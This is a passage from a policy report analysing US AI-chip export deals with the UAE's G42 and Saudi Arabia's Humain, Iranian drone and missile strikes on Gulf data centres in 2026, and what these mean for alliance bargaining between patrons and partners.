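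Days later G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023). Xiao also had a commercial reason, since he did not think Chinese companies led the field. According to NDTV, a CIA officer had quietly hinted to Emirati officials about G42's Chinese links so that the officials could deal with them. Officials in Washington disagreed about this approach.

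At this stage neither side had a written obligation. G42 gave up suppliers and hoped for licences. It could have gone back to Huawei, but it would have had to replace its equipment again. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* advised Washington to "proceed with caution" and to ask what the Emirati government was doing about technology companies other than G42. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, cites press reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm.

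Microsoft set the first binding terms in April 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. G42 moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, and an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" set standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology.

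Microsoft described this as an agreement with both governments, but according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the companies developed it "in close consultation" with them. If the embassy's wording is more accurate, Washington relied on Microsoft to enforce the standards on a company in which Microsoft had just invested $1.5 billion.

The Biden administration approved some chip licences for G42 in 2024. That September it named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India then held. The status did not by itself give the UAE export rights, and the caps of January 2025 would have left the country in the middle tier.

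### The campus in Abu Dhabi

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce those caps. The two governments unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, beginning with 1 gigawatt. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, with nuclear, solar and gas power, and American companies would operate the data centres. The governments would reserve the computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

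The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres as part of a pledge to put $1.4 trillion into the United States. The pledge is more than two and a half times the country's annual output, so it is better read as a goal than a firm spending plan.

In return, the United States agreed to "facilitate" cooperation. *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), a four-paragraph summary published by the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions American security standards, easier Emirati investment in the United States and a working group within 30 days, but no number of chips and no penalty for either side. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which G42 would get a fifth. If all were NVIDIA's GB300s, one year's supply would equal about 1.9 million H100s by CSIS's conversion, or 38 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the country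 import under ordinary licences in three years.

Either government could have dropped the framework without breaking a published commitment. The construction would have been much harder to undo, and the UAE was paying for most of it before it had the chips.

### The first licences

In October 2025 the Commerce Department approved its first exports under the framework, worth billions of dollars, after the UAE agreed to matching investments in the United States. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the approvals covered only American companies, such as Oracle. G42 had expected to own chips too, and argued that its data centres were already secure:

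- It used only Western hardware and kept the computing equipment physically separate from cameras and cooling systems, which attackers often use as a way in.
- It screened customers and staff, and did not allow Chinese nationals to work there.
- It monitored computing loads for sudden changes that might mean a customer was training a very large model.

G42 was also building capacity in the United States and working with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. All three are American companies, so the alternatives protected G42 from a shortage of NVIDIA chips but not from a US government decision to restrict its access.

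The Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 on 19 November. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Each allowance equals about 133,000 H100s, a third more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a vetted foreign company install in one country by the end of 2025.

Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish them, and BIS was still discussing them with the companies when it announced the approvals. Even so, the licences gave Washington more control than any earlier arrangement had, because breaking a licence condition is an offence under American law and BIS can suspend a licence at any time before the chips ship.

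The first chips had arrived by May 2026, a year after the framework. In the meantime, G42 had offered to let American officials monitor its data centres through a "common operating picture", which would use cryptography to track the work on its clusters and show who was using them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February that the system was "unprecedented" and voluntary. After a meeting on 26 March, the State Department said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 could stop sharing the data at any time, but American officials would notice immediately and could refuse the next licence.

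### Humain and the Saudi defence agreement

Humain received its approval the day after Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, at the White House. They signed a Strategic Defense Agreement, and Trump approved the sale of F-35 fighters. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Saudi Arabia agreed to buy nearly 300 Abrams tanks, contribute to American defence costs and affirm that the United States was its "primary strategic partner". The two countries also reached agreements on nuclear power and minerals, and a memorandum gave the kingdom access to American AI systems.

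The Saudis raised their pledge of American investment from $600 billion to $1 trillion, roughly the kingdom's annual economic output. Semafor's *Trump and MBS solidify US-Saudi ties at White House visit* (2025) treats the package as part of a new regional security order.

Trump also made Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally. The status brings military and economic privileges but, according to Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington*, no security commitment. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues would predict this combination of costly weapons and no defence pact for Saudi Arabia.

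Trump also hoped that Saudi Arabia would establish relations with Israel, but the crown prince still insisted on a path to Palestinian statehood first. The crown prince got the fighters and the chips anyway. Either Trump never made them conditional on relations with Israel, or he tried to and gave way. Either way, control over supply did not change the Saudi position on an issue they cared about, just as it had not changed de Gaulle's.

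The United States and Saudi Arabia can both still delay their parts of the deal. The fighters will take years to deliver, further chips will need licences because Saudi Arabia remains in Group D:4, and no public terms bind Riyadh to a schedule for the trillion dollars it has pledged.

### What American intelligence suspected

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached the Chinese armed forces. Middle East Eye reported that G42 had passed the technology to Huawei and that China had used it to increase the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, describes components for targeting and flight systems. In a separate report, Middle East Eye described American intelligence that the UAE had hosted Chinese military personnel at one of its bases. A former senior American official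 told the outlet, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US."

These are anonymous accounts of secret intelligence, and the missile report concerns events before G42 broke with Huawei. None of them alleges that G42 sent American AI chips to China. But if the missile report is true, chip licences would not have stopped the leak it describes, since a company can pass on know-how without moving hardware.

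Xiao said in 2023 that G42 let no sensitive information leak from its American data links. In January 2026 he said the company had spent over two years showing that it was a reliable partner. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties with China.

Smuggling is a smaller danger in Abu Dhabi than in Malaysia, because a few huge sites are easier to inspect than dozens of distributors and an American cloud company has little reason to let its own servers disappear. Remote access is a harder problem. Using American operators does not solve it, because until November 2026 they could legally rent chips abroad to most Chinese customers. Preventing misuse therefore depends on the campus's own customer rules, which the two governments agreed to strengthen, and on checks that a customer in Dubai, for example, is not acting for a company in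 Shenzhen. G42's monitoring could help if it identifies the real users and not just the accounts they use.

### The rule of July 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, in what Washington called Operation Epic Fury. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the fighting began. They pointed to India, which had gained better export terms after becoming a major defence partner.

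On 10 July, BIS took the UAE off the lists for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons, and put it in Country Group A:5 with Japan and Germany. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS first cites decades of cooperation in "countering the malign activities" of Iran and its proxies. It then says that the UAE "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", without saying what the UAE did. Its other reasons include the UAE's position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, over $1 trillion of Emirati investment, and an export control system that BIS considers a model for the region.

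Eighteen months earlier, Poland had cited its service in Iraq and Afghanistan but stayed in the middle tier. BIS was then judging countries mainly by their export controls. In the UAE's case, it gave the most weight to military help and money, so partners now have reason to think that joining an American war will count in their favour when they seek more chips.

Membership of A:5 normally frees a country from most chip licences. BIS wrote an exception for the UAE and freed only the buyers on a list. Some of them can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for certain military, space and industrial goods:

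| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | |
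| Others, including state-owned companies not listed above | No | No | |

BIS expected the whole rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single order can run to tens of thousands of chips, and BIS no longer examines those orders before they ship. The bans on supplying weapons programmes and blacklisted users still apply, and a seller who ships despite knowing of a likely diversion still breaks the law. Other companies can ask to join the list through a procedure that leaves out the Pentagon. The secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

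The UAE reaffirmed its promise of matching investment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Keeping that promise is not a legal condition for staying on the list. BIS issued the rule without public consultation and could withdraw it just as quickly, but a withdrawal would affect only later shipments. G42 therefore has reason to buy as much as it can before April 2027.

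### Business with the president's family

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon paid about $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that Trump and his sons had launched the previous autumn. Senate Banking Democrats cite reports that at least $187 million of the money went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025 MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

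The Democrats list ten later decisions that helped the UAE, including the chip approvals, and say these decisions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Helberg rejected the accusation before Congress, arguing that Washington is keen to sell AI chips abroad and that the UAE could have bought them anyway. No authority has found that anyone acted improperly.

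The order of events doesn't show that the investment secured access to the chips. Several of the decisions had other explanations. Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule helped dozens of countries, and the first approvals, nine months after the deal, left out G42. Humain received the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, but the comparison is imperfect because Saudi Arabia has also courted Trump's family.

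The investment affects leverage whatever its motive was. A president whose family earns money from a partner would lose personally from a quarrel with it, and the partner knows this when it decides how seriously to take a threat.

### Who needed whom

Until 2026 Washington had the stronger position. The UAE could not get comparable chips elsewhere, since Huawei had few to spare, and its ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said publicly that his country was "not hedging". By withholding future supply, Washington obtained the break with Huawei, Microsoft's audit rights, the offer of monitoring and a promise of matching investment, all before G42 received its first chips under the November licence.

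The UAE's strengths were money, cheap energy, building land and its military position. American forces have long operated from Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi, and the war made that access and other Emirati help more valuable. Within five months of the first strikes, G42 no longer needed licences. The war was probably not the only cause, since the May 2025 framework had already pointed that way. Still, the change fits Snyder's argument that a patron loses bargaining power when its need for its partner is obvious. The two countries' armed forces have grown closer since, and in July, according to the UAE Embassy, they set up a joint task force in Abu Dhabi for military uses of AI.

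### Arguments for and against the policy

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the campus by saying that American companies would run the data centres and spread American technology across the region. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that Gulf data centres tied to American firms would help the United States spread its AI faster than China spreads its own. In a memo for the institute (2026), he treats the approvals for G42 and Humain as a precedent for other countries. Brett McGurk, who worked on the Middle East in Biden's White House and now advises Cisco, one of the campus's partners, doubts that America can win the AI race without partners that have "massive capital" and ready energy.

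Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley argued more cautiously in The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (2024) that an overprotective policy could push Gulf countries towards America's adversaries. That risk was real for cloud services and telecoms equipment, but much smaller for the best chips.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that the UAE's help against Iran did not prove that it could "keep a data center secure". His objection seems right, and BIS did not fully answer it because most of its stated reasons concern the alliance. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, disagrees and expects the upgrade to strengthen AI security. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, objected mainly to the Trump family's finances, while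 the Senate Democrats objected to both the finances and G42's past.

Much of the disagreement is about whether American AI companies are short of electricity or chips. A campus in Abu Dhabi helps if they are short of electricity, because they can run chips there that would otherwise wait for a grid connection. If they are short of chips, every GB300 installed in Abu Dhabi is one fewer in Texas. BIS says the July rule will not compromise construction in the United States, but it published no figures to support this. The American share of the campus is easier to justify than G42's, because the U.S. government can give orders to Microsoft or Oracle.

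### Making G42 an American company

BIS responded to that difference by setting a condition for G42 and Core42. They keep their approval after 6 April 2027 only if they "become U.S. companies" by then or successfully apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define the phrase. Becoming a U.S. company might mean moving the headquarters, registering a new company in the United States or selling most of the shares.

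In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies or setting up a new entity in the United States. G42 declined to comment. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, but those stakes had not been enough.

If G42 became American, it would have to obey American courts and regulators directly, so Washington would depend less on threats to stop supplying it. The UAE would give up control of its leading AI company but could expect steadier access to chips. The sale would also put Emirati data centres under American ownership, in a country that Iran had attacked a few months earlier.

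## Gulf data centres in the Iran war of 2026

Iran's attacks on the Gulf gave the first evidence of how war affects American computing abroad. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in their opening strikes. Within two days, Iranian drones had hit American-owned data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Hackers had attacked data centres for years, but physical attacks on them were new, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

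### The attacks from March to July

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into "availability zones", so a fire or power cut in one zone should not stop the others. The UAE region has three zones. On 1 March AWS announced that "objects" had struck one of them and started a fire, 404 Media reported. AWS gave the time as about 4:30 a.m. Pacific, which is 4:30 p.m. in Dubai. Several later accounts put the drones' arrival before dawn, probably because someone mistook the Pacific time for local time.

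The next day AWS blamed drones. Its notice, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, listed direct hits on two sites in the UAE and a near miss that damaged a third in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reports that AWS confirmed structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. According to The Next Web (2026), two of the three UAE zones went offline for more than a day, disrupting banks, payment companies and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf. AWS did not charge customers in the region for March.

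AWS reported new disruption in Bahrain in late March, according to Egypt Independent. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) describes another drone strike there in April. Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April.

A ceasefire held for part of the spring, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war. It gave them an extendable 60 days to agree limits on Iran's nuclear programme and an end to American sanctions, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*. Fighting resumed in early July.

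On 21 July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs the country's missile programme, claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Amazon's cloud region there had already been offline for months, and no independent source had confirmed the attack when TechSpot published *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) the next day. Satellite images then showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The images support the claim of a missile strike but do not establish that the hub was destroyed. By early August, CNN had counted at least five data centres attacked by Iran or the United States, including an Iranian one that American forces struck in response.

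AWS gave its fullest account of the losses on 15 September. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS could not restore data held only in one of the three UAE zones and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or copies they could still reach. According to a copy of the UAE notice in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, AWS was still trying to recover services in the other two zones and was replacing the damaged equipment.

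### Cloud servers or AI chips

The chips Washington licensed for G42 in November 2025 were not in the buildings that Iran hit in March. The UAE announced its first NVIDIA shipments in May, according to The National (2026), and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July. Humain received some chips in December 2025, but it is in Saudi Arabia. The confirmed strikes on data centres were in the UAE and Bahrain.

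AWS's notices describe lost cloud services and customer data but do not mention AI chips. Large cloud regions usually have some AI chips for customers to rent, so Amazon may have lost a few, but the services that failed, such as banking and payments, run mainly on ordinary servers. The attacks therefore show how an enemy treats American-owned computing in a war, but not how Washington would react if Iran destroyed tens of thousands of chips that American companies were waiting to buy.

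### Why Iran chose data centres

Iran said it targeted the sites because they helped the American armed forces. In late March the IRGC declared facilities that American technology companies owned or used in the Gulf to be "legitimate military targets", according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*. The IRGC published a list of 29 sites in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, belonging to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and Palantir. After the July attack it said that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

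Some of this is true. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and the United States has acknowledged using Anthropic's Claude model and Palantir's Maven system for decisions in the war. Muhammad Saad goes further in Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), arguing that the cloud hosting Gulf banks was also processing targeting data, so American military practice had turned civilian buildings into military ones.

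The evidence for that last step is thin. Saad argues that the military used Claude and that Claude runs on AWS. But AWS has data centres on several continents, so neither fact shows that the military's work ran in Dubai or Bahrain. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN more cautiously that a data centre could hold military and commercial data at once, and that an attacker couldn't tell from the building which kind it held.

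The laws of war allow an attack on a civilian building only if the building contributes effectively to military action and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. A contract with the Pentagon is weak evidence that a data centre in Bahrain meets that standard. The July strike looks especially doubtful in law, since the cloud region had been offline for months and any military work on it must have moved long before.

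A simpler explanation is that Iran attacked whatever was valuable and easy to hit. It could not match American air power, so it tried to make the war expensive for the Gulf states and for countries that trade with them. It attacked refineries, ports, airports and tourist attractions as well as data centres. The Middle East Institute finds the logic of this obvious, since warring states have always attacked strategic industries.

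But value alone does not explain the IRGC's list, which consists almost entirely of American companies. According to Saad, G42 was one of only two non-American firms on it, and he thinks it was listed because it chose the United States over Huawei. The economic strategy probably explains why Iran attacked data centres at all, and American ownership or alignment explains which ones it named. A comparison with nearby Chinese-owned cloud sites would not settle the matter, because China buys most of Iran's oil, which gave Iran a separate reason to spare them.

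Iran also tried to deter the United States by threatening a site that it did not go on to attack. In April, in a video that showed images of the site, it threatened Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, which G42's subsidiary Khazna is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. DataCentreNews UK reports that the threat was conditional on the United States attacking Iranian energy infrastructure, such as power plants. In July the United States struck the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. Iran said that it attacked Amazon's sites in Bahrain in retaliation, but it did not attack the campus. It may have considered an unfinished plant too minor, or doubted that its missiles would get through. Attacking the campus would also have used up the threat, which the Iranian state outlet Press TV renewed in October in *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West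 Asia* (2026).

### Who was drawn into whose war

The United States and Israel started the 2026 war by striking Iran over its nuclear programme and missiles, and the Gulf states were then drawn in. No Gulf data centre had been attacked before those strikes. This reverses the usual worry about chips for the Gulf, which is that American data centres there might draw the United States into a regional war. According to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Washington did not meaningfully consult the Gulf governments beforehand. Saad writes that they had privately signalled their concern.

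Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, cutting the combined export capacity of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait by an estimated 6.7 million barrels a day. Strikes on Qatar's Ras Laffan complex stopped its production of liquefied natural gas. Tongfi Kim uses the word entrapment only for conflicts caused by an ally's risky conduct. Writers mostly apply the idea to a strong state with a reckless client, but it fits a weak state equally well when its patron starts a war.

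Entrapment describes the position of some Gulf states better than others. Qatar and Kuwait had kept more independent foreign policies and had less to gain from the war. The UAE had its own disputes with Iran, including a long one over three islands, and Just Security calls it a close and vocal supporter of the American side. Its interests partly matched Washington's, so it was entrapped at most in Snyder's wider sense.

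Data centres were only a small part of the Gulf states' exposure to attack. American forces had used bases in the region for decades, which would have given Iran reason to attack the host countries even if they had no data centres. Japan feared in the late 1950s that American bases would draw it into a war, and the Gulf states were in a similar position in 2026. The data centres gave Iran more targets but probably had little effect on whether it attacked.

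In the CSIS analysis, Joseph Farsakh asks whether alignment with Washington made the Gulf states safer or made them targets. He notes that Iran attacked Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely than the UAE, which had tied itself most closely to the United States and Israel. This supports the idea that alignment increases the risk of attack. But the UAE had recognised Israel and worked with its intelligence services as well as hosting American computing, and nobody can separate the effects of these ties. Keeping more distance from Washington also gave limited protection against economic harm. Goldman Sachs projected that a long war could shrink the economies of Kuwait and Qatar by as much as 14% each, compared with about 5% for the UAE and 3% for Saudi Arabia, which both have pipelines that bypass the Strait of Hormuz.

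### Whether the data centres changed American conduct

American promises, deployments and retaliation during the war showed few signs that hosting data centres commits the United States to defending the host. Just Security concludes that AI deals did not bind the United States to the Gulf's defence, and that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh were coping with the effects of an American war. The UAE did gain a better export status in July, partly as a reward for its help against Iran. In that case military cooperation brought access to chips, the reverse of the effect that hosted computing is supposed to have.

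There is no public evidence that Washington moved air defences to protect a data centre. The United States had air defence systems and radars in Bahrain, and Iran claimed to have attacked them on the same day as Amazon's sites. But the US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain, which is enough to explain the air defences. Iranian weapons damaged Amazon's sites in the country in March and again later, despite any protection they had.

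The best evidence of an effect on US policy is the American strike on an Iranian data centre, which looks like retaliation in kind. Helima Croft of RBC Capital Markets told CNN that the attacks highlighted how far the United States was willing to go to defend these companies. But American aircraft were already bombing Iran every night in July, so adding a data centre to the targets was a small change in policy. The June memorandum also weakens Croft's reading, because Washington signed it with Iran while AWS's Bahrain region was still offline.

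This war cannot directly show whether data centres raise a patron's threshold for intervening, because the patron was already fighting. It does support the doubt about how much of its property a patron would save by fighting, since the war destroyed some of that property in the Gulf. A government that expects such losses has a reason to stay out, at least until someone else starts a war. The prospect did not stop Washington in February, when Amazon's sites were well within Iran's range, but those sites were a small stake compared with the $220 billion that Amazon alone planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. A finished five-gigawatt campus would matter more to such a decision, and Iran's threat against Stargate suggests that Iran understood this.

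### Tripwires

The idea that exposed assets commit a patron to fight comes from the study of small garrisons. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, argued in the 1960s that the American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but deterred one because their deaths would force the United States to fight.

Dan Reiter and Paul Poast dispute this in their 2021 article *The Truth About Tripwires*, arguing that small deployments do not reliably deter. A small force hardly changes the local balance of power, so an attacker may hope to seize what it wants before help arrives. The deaths of a few soldiers also do not compel a government to fight a large war that it would otherwise avoid. In 1983 a bomb in Beirut killed 241 American service members, and President Reagan withdrew the remaining Marines within months. Reiter and Poast argue that larger forces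 deter better because they can resist an attack.

A data centre is a weaker tripwire than a garrison. It cannot resist, it has few staff, and its loss falls first on a company, its insurers and its customers. AWS could tell its customers to move elsewhere, but a besieged garrison cannot move. Washington had not placed Amazon's buildings in Dubai as a pledge to defend the UAE, so it lost little credibility when drones hit them. The Abu Dhabi campus differs in this respect because President Trump unveiled it in person with the Emirati president.

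Iran's conduct fits Reiter and Poast's argument but is not strong support for it. Iran hit American-owned buildings on the second day of the war, so their ownership did not deter it. But a tripwire is meant to deter an attacker with the prospect of war with the patron, and Iran was already at war with the United States. A fairer test would be a crisis in which Iran was considering an attack on the UAE while at peace with the United States. American data centres might have some deterrent effect then, but the events of 2026 give no reason to expect a large one.

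### Signs of boldness and caution in the Gulf

There is no record of emboldenment, in which a Gulf state would have taken risks with Iran because it expected the United States to protect its data centres. Emirati help for the American campaign comes closest, but Iran was attacking the UAE, and self-defence explains the help at least as well. The UAE had sought American chips long before the war. When its officials approached the White House again after the fighting began, they were asking for a reward for a risk the country already faced.

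Clearer signs of caution appear mostly in how Gulf states spread their risks. The UAE has bought and used Cheongung, a South Korean air defence system that costs much less than its American counterparts. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, put more money into a data centre near Paris built around the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco invested in a French quantum computing firm. Farsakh expects the Gulf governments to seek more autonomy without breaking with Washington.

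The UAE moved closer to the United States at the same time. In March, under bombardment, it reaffirmed its $1.4 trillion investment pledge. Snyder's theory allows for both reactions, since a state that depends directly on its patron fears abandonment most when it is in danger. The UAE can buy Korean interceptors and French computing, but it is a small state across the water from Iran and has no other protector as strong as the United States.

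### Liability or reason for protection

Critics and supporters of Gulf data centres agree on most of the facts. Saad argues that the United States made the siting of data centres a "loyalty test" and then exposed the states that passed it. After the July change in export rules, Just Security objected that the policy encourages building critical infrastructure "on a geopolitical fault line", within easy range of drones and missiles.

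According to Just Security, the Gulf states' commitments to American technology in 2025 prompted speculation that they wanted a claim on Washington's support that would outlast the oil trade. The war provided little evidence that such investments would secure American protection. Most of those who still favour building in the Gulf now argue that the danger is manageable, a case that does not depend on data centres attracting protection.

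In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute rejects the belief that nobody knows how to build data centres in contested territory. He told The National that Ukraine had doubled its data-centre capacity under much heavier attack. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Ukraine builds for its own needs and has nowhere else to put its government's computing, whereas an American company renting space in Abu Dhabi can choose Texas instead.

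As critics say, the data centres became targets and hosting them brought no visible protection. But Iran also attacked refineries and gas plants, so the Gulf would not have been safe without the data centres. From the US perspective, the critics' strongest argument is that a campus holding a large share of American AI capacity would give Iran much more leverage than three Amazon buildings did.

### Insurance, hardening and dispersal

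Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that certain insurers were uncomfortable covering the risk to Gulf data centres and that some clients were reconsidering their projects. Just Security cites a cost model in which the war delays construction by six months, raises the cost of everything except the computing equipment by 10%, and adds a yearly war premium of 0.5% of the capital invested. On those assumptions, which it calls relatively conservative, a data centre in the UAE probably earns less than one in the United States. The premium would be $150 million a year on a $30 billion project, the price usually given for Stargate UAE.

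Before the war, the Gulf's advantage was speed. The UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, compared with two years in the United States. A six-month delay more than eliminates that lead.

Integrated Security Systems estimates that perimeter walls and protection for the servers add 5–7% to the cost of a data centre, but it sells blast-proof panels and has an interest in making them sound affordable. Philip Wray, who handles property cover at the insurer MSIG USA, thinks little can be done to harden such large buildings against bombs and drones. Putting them underground would help more, and several Gulf projects are considering it.

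The industry's usual protection is to keep copies in several places, and in March that failed within each region. AWS admitted that the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what its design could withstand. The design assumes that accidents strike independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three zones has a 1% chance of a disastrous fire in a given year. The chance of losing all three is then

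0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. The sum is worthless against an enemy, who can send drones to all three on the same night. Copies in other countries did survive, which is why most AWS customers recovered.

The UAE drew a similar lesson. In September, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the government was revising the five-gigawatt campus because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single site covering ten square miles.

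Dispersing chips across more sites has drawbacks besides construction costs. Splitting a training cluster across distant sites slows training, but it affects answering users' questions much less because each request needs few chips. Inspectors would also have more sites to monitor. One reason to worry less about smuggling from Abu Dhabi than from Malaysia was that the chips would be in a few huge sites, and dispersing them to protect them from missiles weakens that reason.

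Investment has continued, though unevenly. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, confirmed a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund. Humain plans to raise $2.5 billion, and Amazon promised up to 50 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data-centre operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred but foreign ones divided. Winston Ma of New York University warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

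### The lease and the war in December

OpenAI was the most important of those Western tenants. In mid-September it paused its plan to lease a huge data centre in the UAE because of wartime damage to similar sites, according to *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report by the Russian news agency Prime. Days earlier OpenAI had told Bloomberg that it was making "good progress" on its priorities in the country. No American official had to approve the pause, so a partner that hosts private computing can lose part of what it was counting on without any change of policy in Washington.

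OpenAI did not leave the Emirates. On 2 November, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported four new agreements there. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that they cover energy, investment and government services, and that regional funds were discussing a share in a $20–30 billion financing round. None of this puts OpenAI's computing within range of Iran, and neither report describes a return to the lease.

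Khazna finished the first phase of the campus anyway. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that two buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity were complete, which met the schedule Khazna had given in September.

The war had not ended. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported quiet talks between Washington and Tehran in early November, but these had stalled by 7 December. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes continuing strikes by both sides, less intense than in the first weeks, and an American naval blockade of Iran's ports. On 6 December a projectile hit a tanker anchored off Khor Fakkan, on the UAE's east coast.

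## Allies between the United States and China

Alignment with Washington exposed the Gulf states to Iranian missiles. Its harm to the Netherlands and Japan has so far been economic. Both countries make machines that advanced chip factories need, and in 2023 both agreed to restrict sales of those machines to China. Since then they have given up some Chinese business, faced American demands to give up more, and come under pressure from Beijing, though mostly over other issues.

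### The 2023 agreement on chipmaking tools

When BIS restricted advanced chips in October 2022, it also restricted American machines for making them. But no American company makes some of the machines a factory needs. The most important of these are lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML leads that market. Its best models use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), but a factory can still make fairly advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) models by printing each layer in several steps. In Japan, Nikon also makes DUV machines, and Tokyo Electron and Screen make other essential tools.

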